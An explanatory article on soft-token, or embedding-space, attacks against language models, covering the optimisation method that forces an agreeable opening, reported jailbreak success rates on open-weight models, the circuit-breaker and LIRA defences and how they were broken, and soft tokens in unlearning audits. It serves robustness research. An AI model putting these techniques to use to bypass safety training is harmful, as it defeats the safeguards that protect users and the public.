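# Soft-token attacks as worst-case tests of whether longer reasoning makes language models robust

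## What is a soft-token attack, and what does reasoning compute have to do with it?

A soft-token attack, also called an embedding-space attack, makes a language model produce output that the attacker has chosen. Most attacks on language models use written prompts to get a chatbot to break its rules. A soft-token attacker instead feeds the model lists of numbers, which a program adjusts step by step until the model produces the chosen output. The attacker needs a copy of the model's internal parameters, so nobody can do this through an ordinary chat window. Researchers use the attack to test how well a model resists an unusually strong attacker. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (January 2025) used it on OpenAI's o1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, to find out whether longer reasoning makes a model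 harder to subvert.

### From text to numbers

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the next prediction might give "the" a probability of 0.77. Repeating this produces a whole answer, in which each word depends on the prompt and the words before it.

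The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with published parameters and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. A neural network can only do arithmetic, so the first step replaces each token with its embedding vector, the list of numbers that stands for that token. In the gpt-oss models each vector has 2,880 numbers, so the full table, with one row per token, has about 580 million. The vectors then pass through the layers of the network, and a second matrix and a function called softmax turn the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as the textbook chapter *Transformers* explains.

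An embedding vector is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Tokens with similar meanings tend to lie close together. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's pictures, "sweet" is closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "fried". With only 201,088 tokens in a space of 2,880 dimensions, almost every point belongs to no token, so nobody can type it. The network's layers can still process such a point, and soft-token attacks depend on this.

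### Why vectors are easier to attack than text

Suppose an attacker controls ten tokens in a prompt and wants the model to answer "42" to a multiplication problem. If the ten tokens have to be text, each can be any of 201,088 tokens, which makes about 10^53 combinations. There is nothing halfway between one token and the next, so the attacker cannot improve a prompt by small degrees. People search these combinations by hand or with programs, but they have to swap tokens and see what happens. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), attackers can apply gradient methods directly to images because images are continuous, while the discreteness of text is one of the main obstacles to attacking language systems.

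An attacker could instead set the ten vectors directly. The attacker first defines a loss, a number that falls as the model gives more probability to the answer the attacker wants (usually minus the logarithm of that probability). Every step from the vectors to the loss is arithmetic that calculus can handle, so a program can work out how slightly raising each of the 28,800 numbers in the vectors would change the loss. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The program moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats. This process is called gradient descent. Developers also use it to train the model, but training adjusts the model's parameters, while the attack leaves them fixed and adjusts the input.

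Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, used this update at each step:

new e = e − α · sign(∇L)

Here e is the set of attacker's vectors, α is the step size, L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every number in the vectors moves up or down by the same amount. Schwinn and colleagues tried five versions of gradient descent and found this one the most stable. They also updated all the attacked vectors at once, whereas earlier attacks on text had changed tokens one at a time.

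A vector that someone has chosen in this way, with no requirement that it match a token in the vocabulary, is a soft token.

### A harmless origin

Soft tokens come from work on adapting models with fewer resources. In 2021, developers usually adapted a large model to a task by fine-tuning it, which adjusts all its parameters and produces a separate full-sized copy for each task. Writing a good prompt took far fewer resources but worked less well. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt scored 71.8, while a fine-tuned version of Google's T5 one-sixteenth the size scored 89.3.

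In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the model and trained only a few extra vectors in front of the input, called a "soft prompt". *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) explains the procedure for general readers. The developer attaches a fixed number of vectors, say twenty, to the embedded text of each training example. The model makes a prediction, and a program compares it with the correct answer to compute the loss. The gradient flows back through the whole network, but only the twenty vectors change. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, describes the benefit as turning a discrete search for the best text prompt into a continuous one.

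Prompt tuning worked well, and it worked better on larger models. On the 11-billion-parameter T5, where five soft tokens amount to 20,480 numbers, it matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, and even a single soft token gave strong results. Lester and colleagues suggested that a larger model needs less of a signal to steer it towards a given behaviour. That would help developers, but it could also help attackers.

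Lester and colleagues also tried to interpret the trained vectors by looking up the real tokens nearest to each one. The tokens nearest to a single soft token often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". But the nearest tokens across the whole prompt, read in order, made little sense, so an attacker can't simply read a soft prompt off as a sentence and type it into a chat window.

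Soft prompts are still used for benign purposes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) add a soft prompt to an application's confidential instructions to stop the model from revealing them. Whether a soft token helps or harms depends only on the target in the loss, so prompt tuning becomes a soft-token attack when the attacker's answer replaces the correct one.

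### Who can run the attack, and how researchers score it

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, or weights. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. For soft-token attacks, the relevant knowledge is the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. OpenAI keeps the weights of o1 private, and outsiders reach the model through an interface that accepts text and images but not embedding vectors. Zaremba and colleagues call soft tokens an unrealistic attack because standard access does not allow it. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks in general rest on very strong assumptions, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

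The usual score is the attack success rate. Because a model draws its tokens at random, an attack can fail once and succeed the next time with the same prompt. Zaremba and colleagues take several responses to each of many prompts and measure the share that meet the attacker's goal. This is easy to judge when the goal is "output 42", but when the goal is harmful advice, human graders often disagree about whether a response is harmful enough to count.

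An attacker can optimise soft tokens for a single prompt or look for one set that works on many, which is called a universal attack. The version defined by Schwinn and colleagues lowers the average loss over a collection of prompts, and researchers can then test the resulting tokens on prompts left out of the optimisation. Success on those prompts is more informative, because the tokens cannot just be forcing out one fixed reply.

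Researchers often limit the attacker too. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a step along the gradient and, if that step leaves the permitted region, moves back inside before taking the next. In attacks on images, the region is usually a small neighbourhood of the original picture, so that people cannot see the change. For soft tokens, the limit can be on the vector's length (its distance from zero). An unrestricted soft token can grow to any length, while a norm-capped one is scaled back every few steps to the average length of an ordinary embedding vector.

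The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Ordinary training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over inputs x and correct answers y. Adversarial training looks for the model with the lowest average loss after an attacker has done its worst to each input:

minimise over f: the average of [ the maximum over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

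T is the set of changes the attacker may make. Finding the inner maximum means running an attack repeatedly throughout training, which takes a lot of compute. The method also usually loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zaremba and colleagues see a deeper problem, which is that developers have to know T in advance. They liken the safety of language models to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find new ones.

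### What longer reasoning might add

A reasoning model works through a question in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, before giving its final answer. Developers teach it to do this late in training, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and logic puzzles. The computation the model uses on a question is its reasoning compute, also called inference-time or test-time compute. Each token in the chain requires another run through the network, so the chain's length is a fair measure of reasoning compute.

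Raising reasoning compute can be as simple as changing a line of text. The gpt-oss models accept a setting of low, medium or high in their system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation, and OpenAI trained them to write longer chains on average at higher settings. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model scored 50.4% at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, without outside tools. Each further gain takes more and more extra length, since accuracy on most tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of length. Longer reasoning also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical benchmarks, both gpt-oss models did better at high than at medium, but they also spent more tokens on the questions they got wrong.

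It is less obvious why longer reasoning should protect a model from an attacker. In the mathematical tests that Zaremba and colleagues built, each prompt opens with an order to ignore any text between two tags. The attacker controls that text, and a problem such as 72 × 77 follows it. The opening order is a security specification, an instruction to resist the attacker's part of the input. A specification can also come from training. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above anything a tool returns.

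Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely. The model must be able to separate the parts of its input, a specification must exist, the model must know it, and the model must apply it correctly, including in cases unlike anything in its training. They claim that longer reasoning helps with the fourth condition and make no claim about the other three. They compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge. In this analogy, the experiments test whether judges do better with more time when the law is clear.

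In one of their transcripts, for example, the attacker had used ordinary text to fill the space between the tags with 22 examples that all gave 42 as the answer. In its chain of thought, the model considers 42 as a possible reply, returns to the instruction to ignore the tagged text, and then calculates 66 × 53 = 3,498. A model that answers immediately can't take those intermediate steps. If the protection generally works this way, it has a big advantage over adversarial training, because nobody needs to guess the attack beforehand. It would also differ from simply making models bigger, which Zaremba and colleagues say has done little for robustness without adversarial training.

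However, longer reasoning might not help against soft-token attacks. The soft tokens stay in the input while the model writes its chain of thought, so every step of the reasoning depends on them as much as the final answer does. An attacker with access to the weights can also optimise the tokens to make a chain of thought that leads to the wrong answer more likely. In that case, more reasoning might only add text that the attacker can influence.

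This is why soft tokens are a hard test of the idea. Zaremba and colleagues hoped that such a test might set an upper bound on how often attackers succeed. But nobody faces soft-token attacks through an API. If extra reasoning lowers their success rate, that could mean reasoning also protects a model against the weaker attackers it will really meet, or only that long chains of thought make this particular attack harder to optimise.

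## What had these attacks shown on open models?

Before OpenAI tested o1, researchers had run soft-token attacks mainly on small open-weight chat models, which answer without first writing a chain of thought. The attacks nearly always succeeded. In 2024 a new defence appeared to stop most of them, but a stronger version of the attack then succeeded against it on every request. A low success rate on any model, including o1, may therefore mean that the attack was weak.

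### Getting past safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Schwinn and colleagues tried to bypass this training in four models with about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard. They kept each harmful request as ordinary text and added 1, 5 or 20 soft tokens after it, because optimising the request's own vectors risked making the rest of the reply worse. They also used soft tokens to recover facts that developers had tried to make a model forget.

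The attack aimed only for an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is a guide". The loss was the cross-entropy of that opening:

L(e) = − Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, e, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the request, e is the set of soft tokens, and yⱼ is the jth token of the opening. The attacker doesn't need to supply any harmful text, because once a reply begins with agreement, the model tends to continue in the same way. It predicts each new token from the ones before it.

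The soft tokens started as the embedding vectors of a row of exclamation marks, and each signed gradient step moved every number in them up or down by 0.001. An attack on a single request needed nine steps on average before the model produced the opening. Nine steps can move each number by at most 0.009, so the attacker did not have to search far from ordinary text.

The attack was also fast. In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS later in 2024, Schwinn and colleagues found that it took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, depending on the model. Four attacks that had to produce real text took 213 to 2,216 seconds.

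### One attempt or twenty

To score the first experiments, a program searched each response for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "Sorry". A response with none of them counted as a success. Schwinn and colleagues then counted successes in two ways. One used only the response from the first step at which the model gave the target opening. The other, the cumulative success rate, used responses from every tenth step of a 200-step attack, which makes 20 responses per request:

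cumulative success rate = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ

There are n requests, and δᵢ is 1 if at least one response to request i succeeds and 0 otherwise. Requiring only one success per request can greatly raise the measured success rate. If each response had an independent 20% chance of success, the cumulative rate after 20 responses would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The real responses were not independent, since each came from a later stage of the same optimisation, but the cumulative rate still can't fall as responses are added.

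With 20 soft tokens per request, the two measures gave these results:

| Model | First response with the target opening | Cumulative, over 20 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.5% | 100% |
| LlamaGuard | 95.8% | 100% |
| Mistral | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Vicuna | 93.3% | 97.9% |

Llama 2 was the hardest model to attack and the only one on which extra soft tokens clearly helped. With one soft token, the cumulative rate was 89.4% and the first-response rate was 53.8%.

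Schwinn and colleagues defend the cumulative measure by arguing that a safe model should not give a harmful response even when asked repeatedly. That seems right for open-weight models, since an attacker can try as often as they like and keep the best result. But this measure tends to give higher success rates than the one Zaremba and colleagues used for o1, which is the share of all sampled responses that are harmful. Llama 2, with a cumulative rate of 100%, could be just as vulnerable as another model with a rate of, say, 30% under the o1 measure.

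Searching for refusal phrases is also a crude test, because it counts nonsense as a successful attack and a harmful reply containing "Sorry" as a refusal. Schwinn and colleagues therefore used a separate classifier to score toxicity. The attack raised toxicity significantly on Llama 2, LlamaGuard and Mistral, but not on Vicuna. They also measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Perplexity was lower with the attack than without it, which is some evidence that the output was not gibberish, although repetitive text can also have low perplexity. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

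In the published version, Schwinn and colleagues switched to HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and had a language model judge whether each response was harmful. The cumulative success rate was 100% on every model they attacked, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. So the high rates didn't depend on the refusal phrases or on the models being small.

### One set of soft tokens for many requests

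A universal attack reuses one set of soft tokens across requests instead of optimising a new set for each. Schwinn and colleagues optimised universal soft tokens on 130 requests, a quarter of their collection, and tested them on the rest. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful conversations to remove its safety training, which gave a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps. The soft tokens reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90, using about a quarter of the memory and no examples of harmful replies. The published version repeated the comparison on HarmBench, with half the requests used for optimisation. There, the soft tokens reached 91.6% after 20 steps, compared with the same 88.8% for fine-tuning.

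This comparison shows that the attack takes little compute. It is weaker evidence about the limits of fine-tuning, because a longer run on more data might have done better than 88.8%.

Running the attack for too long could lower its success rate. By step 200, the universal soft tokens' success rate on unseen requests was between 66.9% and 89.7%, and it was lowest with 20 soft tokens. The final tokens did worse than earlier ones in every setting that Schwinn and colleagues tried. They suspected overfitting, in which the tokens become better suited to the requests used to build them and less effective on others.

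These soft tokens are "universal" in that they work across requests, but they generally don't work on other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes an experiment on eight language models, grouped by the length of their embedding vectors. The researchers optimised 80 soft tokens on one model and fed them to the others in its group, where they seemed to have no effect, however well they worked on the original model. Text attacks, by contrast, often do carry over between models.

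When Schwinn and colleagues replaced each vector with the nearest real token, the attack stopped working. But they produced text attacks indirectly, by using universal soft tokens to disable Llama 2's refusals and then asking the model to write text prompts that would get around safety training. With 200 such prompts for each unseen request, the success rate was 43.6%. Without the soft tokens, Llama 2 generally declined to write the prompts.

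### The circuit-breaker dispute

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presented the most promising defence of 2024. Zou and colleagues trained the model so that it could not continue a harmful answer, whatever had caused it to start one, rather than training it against particular attacks.

As a model processes text, each layer produces vectors called representations. Circuit-breaker training compares those of the original model, r, with those of the model in training, r′. It uses one set of harmful texts, h, and one set of harmless texts, b, with a loss for each:

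L_harmful = max(0, cos(r(h), r′(h)))

L_harmless = ‖r(b) − r′(b)‖

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the first loss turns the representations of harmful text away from their original direction, so the model refuses or produces incoherent text. Lowering the second keeps everything else as it was. Training takes 150 steps, and the weighting shifts gradually from the first loss to the second. Zou and colleagues reasoned that every successful attack has to produce the same harmful representations, so a defence that disrupts them should work even against attacks nobody has seen yet.

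They tested this with ten kinds of prompt, from plain requests to soft tokens, and called the soft-token attack "an unrealistically strong threat model". Circuit breakers cut the success rate of soft-token attacks from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral 7B, and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3 8B. Against a Mistral model adversarially trained on a text attack, soft-token attacks still succeeded 46.3% of the time.

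There was already reason to doubt the 15.7%, because a text attack called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 23.3% of the time on the same defended Mistral model. An attacker who controls all the input vectors can copy any text prompt by setting the vectors to the embeddings of its tokens, so the best possible soft-token attack must do at least as well as the best text attack of the same length. Zou and colleagues' soft-token attack kept the original request in place, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the optimisation probably missed more effective soft-token inputs.

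Schwinn and colleagues attacked both defended models again and reached a cumulative success rate of 100% on each. The new attack differed from the first in its optimiser, the starting point of the vectors and the number of responses generated, but needed no additional access. They also allowed 2,000 steps for these two models, ten times as many as for the others. Universal soft tokens optimised on half of HarmBench succeeded on 97.5% of the other requests for Mistral and 96.25% for Llama 3.

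Some of the jump from 9.6% to 100% comes from the way of counting, because 20 responses give the attacker more chances than one. The attacker may also have supplied the beginning of the reply. The first version of Schwinn and colleagues' paper describes generating text after the request, the soft tokens and the target opening. If the opening was already in the input, it could explain much of the attack's success on undefended models. Zou and colleagues found that starting the model's reply with an agreeable sentence, without soft tokens, succeeded 95.0% of the time on the original Mistral and 84.9% on the original Llama 3. With circuit breakers, these rates fell to 4.9% and 3.3%, so an agreeable opening alone can't explain the 100%.

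The dispute shows why successes and failures in these tests carry different weight. The worst case for a model is the maximum success rate over all possible soft tokens. Any particular attack finds only one candidate e, so what it measures is a lower bound:

success rate of e ≤ maximum over all e′ of the success rate of e′

A single successful attack can prove that a model is vulnerable, but a failed attack shows only that the optimiser, with the settings used, did not find tokens that work.

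Circuit breakers may still be useful against people who can only send text. In Schwinn and colleagues' own tests, no text attack they ran succeeded more than 23.3% of the time on the defended Mistral, and none succeeded on the defended Llama 3. But they could not run the strongest text attack, which needs a handwritten template for each model, because the attack's developers had not supplied templates for these two.

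Success rates still vary widely with the settings. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, attacked three open models with vectors that had to stay close to those of the original prompt. They used HarmBench requests that the models refused without an attack:

| Model | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 35.6% |
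| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 72.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6% | 49.3% |

The first column may make all three models look more resistant to soft tokens than they are. The unrestricted attack by Schwinn and colleagues had already reached a cumulative 100% on Llama 2 with requests from the same benchmark. Ciosek and colleagues were looking for the fastest attacks rather than the strongest, and they acknowledge that some of the low rates reflect the limits of the attacks. The attacker may not need a gradient. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and Sirri (2026) drew unsafe replies from every open-weight model they tested by adding random noise to the prompt's vectors.

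### What "full control" means in a later defence

Unrestricted soft tokens can't show whether one defence is better than another if they break every defence. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) therefore varied how much of each embedding vector the attacker could change. They used the attack to test a new defence, LIRA, which trains a model to represent a harmful instruction the same way as a similar instruction that it already refuses.

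Ordinary safety training changes the model's behaviour at any point between reading the request and writing the reply. LIRA blocks the part of the training signal that comes directly from the positions of the reply, so training mostly changes how the model represents the request. A second version, AdLIRA, adds adversarial training inside the network. The first third of the layers learns to produce representations that get around the defence, and the middle third then learns to neutralise them. Because the attacks are changes to the model's early layers, developers don't have to collect attack prompts.

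Unlike Schwinn and colleagues, Easley and Farquhar optimised the vectors of the harmful request itself. Each attack ran for 500 steps and aimed at the first 16 tokens of a harmful reply. In Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models, an embedding vector has 3,584 numbers. The weakest attacker could change 1/32 of them, which is 112 numbers at the same places in every vector, and the strongest could change them all. A separate language model judged the replies. These are the success rates for the strongest attacker:

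| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own training | 86.9% | 95.3% | 93.8% |
| Gradient difference | 89.8% | 93.9% | 57.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 52.3% | 93.7% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 18.1% | 75.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 9.6% | 49.2% | 28.1% |

Gradient difference, a simpler method, trains the model away from harmful replies while preserving harmless ones. AdLIRA did best on all three models. On Gemma 2 9B, it stopped more attacks when the attacker could change every number than the older defences did when the attacker could change only 1/32 of them. It had almost no effect on the 9B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but lowered the 2B model's score by 5.9 percentage points.

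Easley and Farquhar say that AdLIRA prevents about half of attacks on Gemma 2 9B even when the attacker has full control of the embedding space, and they present the attack as an upper bound on what attackers can do. However, an appendix describes another restriction on every attacker in the table. At each step, the program set every gradient entry below a threshold (0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B) to zero, so the attacker could not use those entries. Without the threshold, they report, the attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods".

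"Full control" means that the attacker could change any number in the vectors, but only where the slope was steep enough. The results can be used to compare defences under that restriction, but they do not give an upper bound, because an attacker without the restriction would almost always get past AdLIRA too.

Easley and Farquhar call the threshold small, noting that it is far below 0.025, a low estimate of the typical difference between two tokens' embeddings in a single dimension. But the threshold applies to slopes and 0.025 is a distance, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the attacker loses. The threshold's large effect on the results is better evidence. A threshold on slopes could also make a defence look stronger than it is if the defence only makes the slopes shallow, since the attack would stall even if vectors that break the model were close by.

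The threshold also makes it hard to compare models. AdLIRA let through 9.6% of attacks on the 2B version of Gemma and 49.2% on the 9B version. But the threshold for the 2B version was 0.00001, five times that for the 9B version, which restricted the attacker more tightly. The gap may therefore not mean that larger models are harder to protect.

AdLIRA did much better against text attacks. Easley and Farquhar used the PEZ attack, which optimises vectors but replaces each one with the nearest real token every time it runs the model. With 60 added tokens and ten tries per request, PEZ succeeded 57.1% of the time on the original Gemma 2 9B, 22.2% with circuit breakers and 1.5% with AdLIRA. A standard version had succeeded only about 2% of the time on the undefended 2B model, so they had strengthened it with more steps, more tokens and several tries. The 1.5% is more convincing because the strengthened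 attack worked well on the undefended 9B model.

Easley and Farquhar had considered a more obvious way to limit soft tokens, restricting how far the vectors can move, but decided against it after examining successful unrestricted attacks. The optimised vectors had almost the same length and direction as the ones they started from, so a cap at the average length of an ordinary embedding vector would probably have done little to stop those attacks.

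## How much can a single soft token make a model say?

A single soft token can make a model write more than a thousand tokens of text that the attacker chose. This is possible because an embedding vector holds far more information than a model needs to tell one token from another. A successful attack is therefore hard to interpret, because the soft token itself may have supplied the answer.

### The capacity of one vector

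Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, began with a simple upper limit. A vector of 2,048 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds

2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits

A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most log₂(128,256) bits, or about 17. One vector could therefore encode at most

32,768 / 16.97 ≈ 1,931 tokens

An ordinary embedding vector takes up the same 32,768 bits to identify just one token. The attacker can put the rest to use.

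These are the dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model. To see how much of the space a model can really use, Kuratov and colleagues placed one soft token in front of a passage and optimised it for up to 5,000 steps. A length counted as a success if the model then predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. They used passages from old books and, separately, strings of random words:

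| Model | Numbers in the vector | Upper limit (tokens) | Book passages (tokens) | Random words (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,098 | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 1,931 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 3,862 | 1,568 | 792 |

The record of 1,568 tokens comes from the 8B model, whose vectors are twice as long as the 1B model's. That is about 41% of the upper limit, while the 1B model reached about 27%. Pythia, an older model, did much worse with vectors of the same length, and Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better pretraining lets a model use more of a vector's capacity.

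For both Llama models, fan fiction posted after October 2024 gave the same maximum lengths as the old books. The models could not have seen this fan fiction during training, which suggests that the results for the books did not depend on memorisation.

Even 41% overstates how much information the vector supplies. A language model can predict much of an ordinary passage, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Kuratov and colleagues measured the vector's contribution by how much it reduced cross-entropy, the number of bits needed to specify the text given the model's predictions. On the 8B model, the reduction averaged 4,866 bits for book passages and 4,541 for random words, although the longest book passages were about twice as long as the longest random-word sequences. Both averages are about 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits.

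More vectors hold more text, almost in proportion. Sixteen of them were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to reproduce 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

### How the model gets the text back out

A weakness of the 99% test is that it uses teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. In ordinary use the model predicts from its own earlier output, so one early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

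*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 1,568-token experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 99.96% under teacher forcing but averaged 40% when the model generated the text on its own, choosing the most probable token each time. The standard deviation was 49 percentage points, which suggests that the model reproduced some passages almost completely and others hardly at all. When the optimisation didn't reach perfect accuracy, the errors were almost always in the first two tokens, where they most disrupt the text that follows.

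Their own method optimises the vector until the model produces the first token of the passage, then the first two, and so on, stopping when it can't add the next token within a fixed number of steps. With this method, the same model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens perfectly without help. Confining the vector to a small number of directions raised the average to 1,697. The original record is therefore a reasonably good estimate of capacity, even though many of the original vectors would not have worked in practice.

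Tarasov and colleagues also tested which layers the model uses to read the text from the stored vector. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions. The researchers blocked attention to the vector in one layer at a time. Blocking it in the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the passage. Some deeper layers directed 20–60% of their attention to the vector, but blocking it in any one of them made little difference.

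Later layers help to unpack the text. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, down to its first few layers and briefly retrained each shortened version. With one layer, the model could recover 119 tokens from a vector, compared with 625 for eight layers and 774 for the full model. In the same experiment, larger models recovered more tokens than smaller ones from the same family. A soft-token attacker may therefore be able to make a bigger model produce more text from a single vector.

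Adding a vector that stores text can make the model worse at other tasks. For each question in two multiple-choice tests, Tarasov and colleagues optimised a vector to reproduce the question's text, then placed it before the question, which the model could still read in full. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to about 40%, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, where the model had to write out its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero and the model gave no valid answers. A random vector in the same position did little harm, so the damage came from the optimisation, not just from an unfamiliar input.

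Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored HellaSwag accuracy to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Tarasov and colleagues describe the vectors as "brittle steering", meaning that they make the model output a sequence without giving it content it can use in other ways. These vectors were optimized for only one objective, though, and an attacker who wants the model to keep working can add that goal to the loss.

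### A scaling law for control

A little over a year before the first cramming paper, Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, had measured the same kind of control as a security problem. Fort added an optimised change to the vectors of the first few tokens in a random context and tried to force a random sequence as the continuation. The longest sequence that the attack could force half the time followed a simple law:

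t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose vectors the attacker controls, f is the share of each vector that the attacker can change, and n is the number of different contexts in which the same change must work, each with its own target. The constant κ, which depends on the model, is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate in a single context by fully controlling one vector.

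For Pythia-1.4B, Fort estimated κ at 119 to 128, depending on the experiments used. This is close to the 139 tokens of random words that Kuratov and colleagues later recovered from one vector on the same model. Across the Pythia models, κ grew roughly in proportion to the vector's number of dimensions, and the attacker needed about 15 to 25 bits of input to control one bit of output.

In Fort's comparison on the smallest Pythia model, an attacker needed about eight text tokens to control one output token, while a single soft token could control 24, making it about 200 times as powerful. Soft tokens are stronger because they carry more information. A soft token's 512 numbers hold 8,192 bits, compared with about 16 for a text token. That difference alone would predict a factor of about 500, so text was the more efficient attack per bit.

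Fort concludes that forcing users to send text is a strong defence, because it takes away most of the attacker's information. The text search was fairly simple, picking the best token for each position in turn. A better search might narrow the gap, but it would have to be enormously better to close it.

Putting other text between the attacked vectors and the output offers less protection. The attack on the smallest model lost no strength with up to 100 tokens in between, and after 2,000 tokens one vector could still dictate about eight output tokens. The intervening tokens were random, however, so the result may not carry over to a chain of thought, which the model writes in response to the attack.

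### Recovering a fact or supplying it

If one vector can hold a whole passage, it can also hold the answer to a question. This became a problem for researchers who wanted to use soft tokens to test unlearning, in which developers train a model to stop producing particular information, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch.

Schwinn and colleagues used soft tokens to attack a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 simple questions with GPT-4's help and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right keyword. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly. The unlearned version answered 3.6% correctly without soft tokens and 30.9% with them. They had optimized the soft tokens only to produce an agreeable opening that did not give away the answer, so they concluded that much of the knowledge was still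 in the model.

The three percentages are not directly comparable. The 30.9% is a cumulative rate over many responses, including some decoded from the model's intermediate layers. With only the final layer, which is what normal operation uses, the best rate was 25.5%. Schwinn and colleagues also drew 100 responses to each question without soft tokens, at a setting that makes the output more varied, and the cumulative rate was 27.8%. Repeated attempts could therefore explain most of the apparent gain. Combining repeated attempts with soft tokens gave 38.2%, which is higher than the original model's rate in one attempt.

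Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that soft tokens can draw out text even if the model never learned it. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and counted the soft tokens needed to make a model give a particular answer. A Llama 2 model never trained on TOFU needed 3.07 on average. A version trained on TOFU needed 2.95, and versions trained on it and then treated with one of seven unlearning methods needed 3.06 to 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. With more optimisation steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

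Chen and colleagues also tried strings of random characters, to rule out any help from training data. One soft token could force a model to output more than 150 characters, and ten could force more than 400. Each character was one of 94, or about 6.6 bits, so a 150-character string contains just under 1,000 bits. That is well within the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured, and Chen and colleagues did not look for the maximum.

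This is a convincing objection to any audit that optimises soft tokens for the answer itself. If an untouched model gives the answer as easily as one that has learned it, the audit is measuring the strength of the attack rather than what the model has learned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the auditor to know the answer in advance.

But Schwinn and colleagues did not optimise for the answers. On TOFU, which they also tested, the target was always "Sure, the answer is". The gradient contained no information about what should follow, so the soft tokens could not store it. Their universal soft tokens, optimised on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, reached a 28.6% success rate on the rest. Using more soft tokens lowered the success rate, from 30.9% with one to 25.5% with twenty. If the soft tokens had been supplying the facts, adding more should have raised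 it.

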